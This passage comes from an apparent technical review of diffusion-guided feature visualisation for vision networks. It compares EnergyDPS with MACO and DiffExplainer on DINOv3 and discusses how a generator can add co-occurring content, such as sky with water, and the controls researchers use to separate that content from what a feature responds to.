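where $\zeta_i$ is a step size. The feature is evaluated on the predicted clean image because the network under study has learned from photographs and might respond unpredictably to noise. No text prompt is involved, which Zhou and colleagues consider an advantage, since words may not describe what an internal feature responds to.

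EnergyDPS was compared on 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision network, with MACO, which optimises an image without a generator, and DiffExplainer, which optimises a prompt. The average feature values were similar, at 16.2, 16.5 and 15.3. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images showed a common idea, without knowing which method had produced the set. On a scale from 1 to 4, EnergyDPS scored 2.92, MACO 1.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95, and two AI raters agreed that EnergyDPS was best. These ratings don't measure whether anyone could predict the feature's response to a new image.

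#### Realism and borrowed content

As with other regularisers, some of what the picture shows may come from the generator. The formula for $q$ makes it possible to say exactly when this happens. Suppose a feature depends only on the amount of water $w$, and 95% of natural images with that much water also show sky. Then

$$q(\text{sky}\mid w)=\frac{p(\text{sky},w)\,e^{\beta s(w)}}{p(w)\,e^{\beta s(w)}}=p(\text{sky}\mid w)=0.95.$$

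A perfect sampler would draw sky in 95% of those images, even though the feature ignores sky. Its pictures would be as ambiguous as the neuron's top photographs, because both reflect what tends to occur together in nature. A generator reproduces more of these coincidences as it imitates natural images more faithfully. An unguided attack on a robust network should be less likely to add sky.

Zhou and colleagues found that very different images can excite a feature about equally. They raised one feature while also pulling the image towards a fixed text prompt with increasing strength. The feature's value stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the content of the images changed greatly, so something other than the feature determines which image appears. They also accept that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the network uses.

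Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether the image's content came from the starting word by beginning the search with a misleading one, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The search still arrived at features of the right class, so the starting word had no lasting effect. They also added the most prominent cue from the written explanation to the prompt, which raised the classifier's response. But Stable Diffusion generated those images too. If it usually adds snow to images of huskies, the test can't separate the effect of the huskies from that of the snow.

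A researcher can learn more by running the generator twice from the same starting noise, once with the neuron's guidance and once without, or once to raise the neuron's activation and once to lower it. Whatever appears in both images probably comes from the generator. An attribute that appears only with guidance may affect the neuron's activation, but the generator may also add things that usually appear with that attribute.

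Real photographs provide a stronger check. Augustin and colleagues used their method to generate images that CLIP and an ImageNet classifier labelled differently. These images suggested that CLIP took plain waffles for a "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table for a "wooden spoon". The researchers then searched a large collection of web images and found real examples on which CLIP made the same mistakes. A similar test of the neuron linked to sand could use photographs of sand without crabs and of crabs away from sand. Finding out whether sand had excited the neuron in one particular photograph would still require replacing the sand in that photograph and measuring the neuron again.
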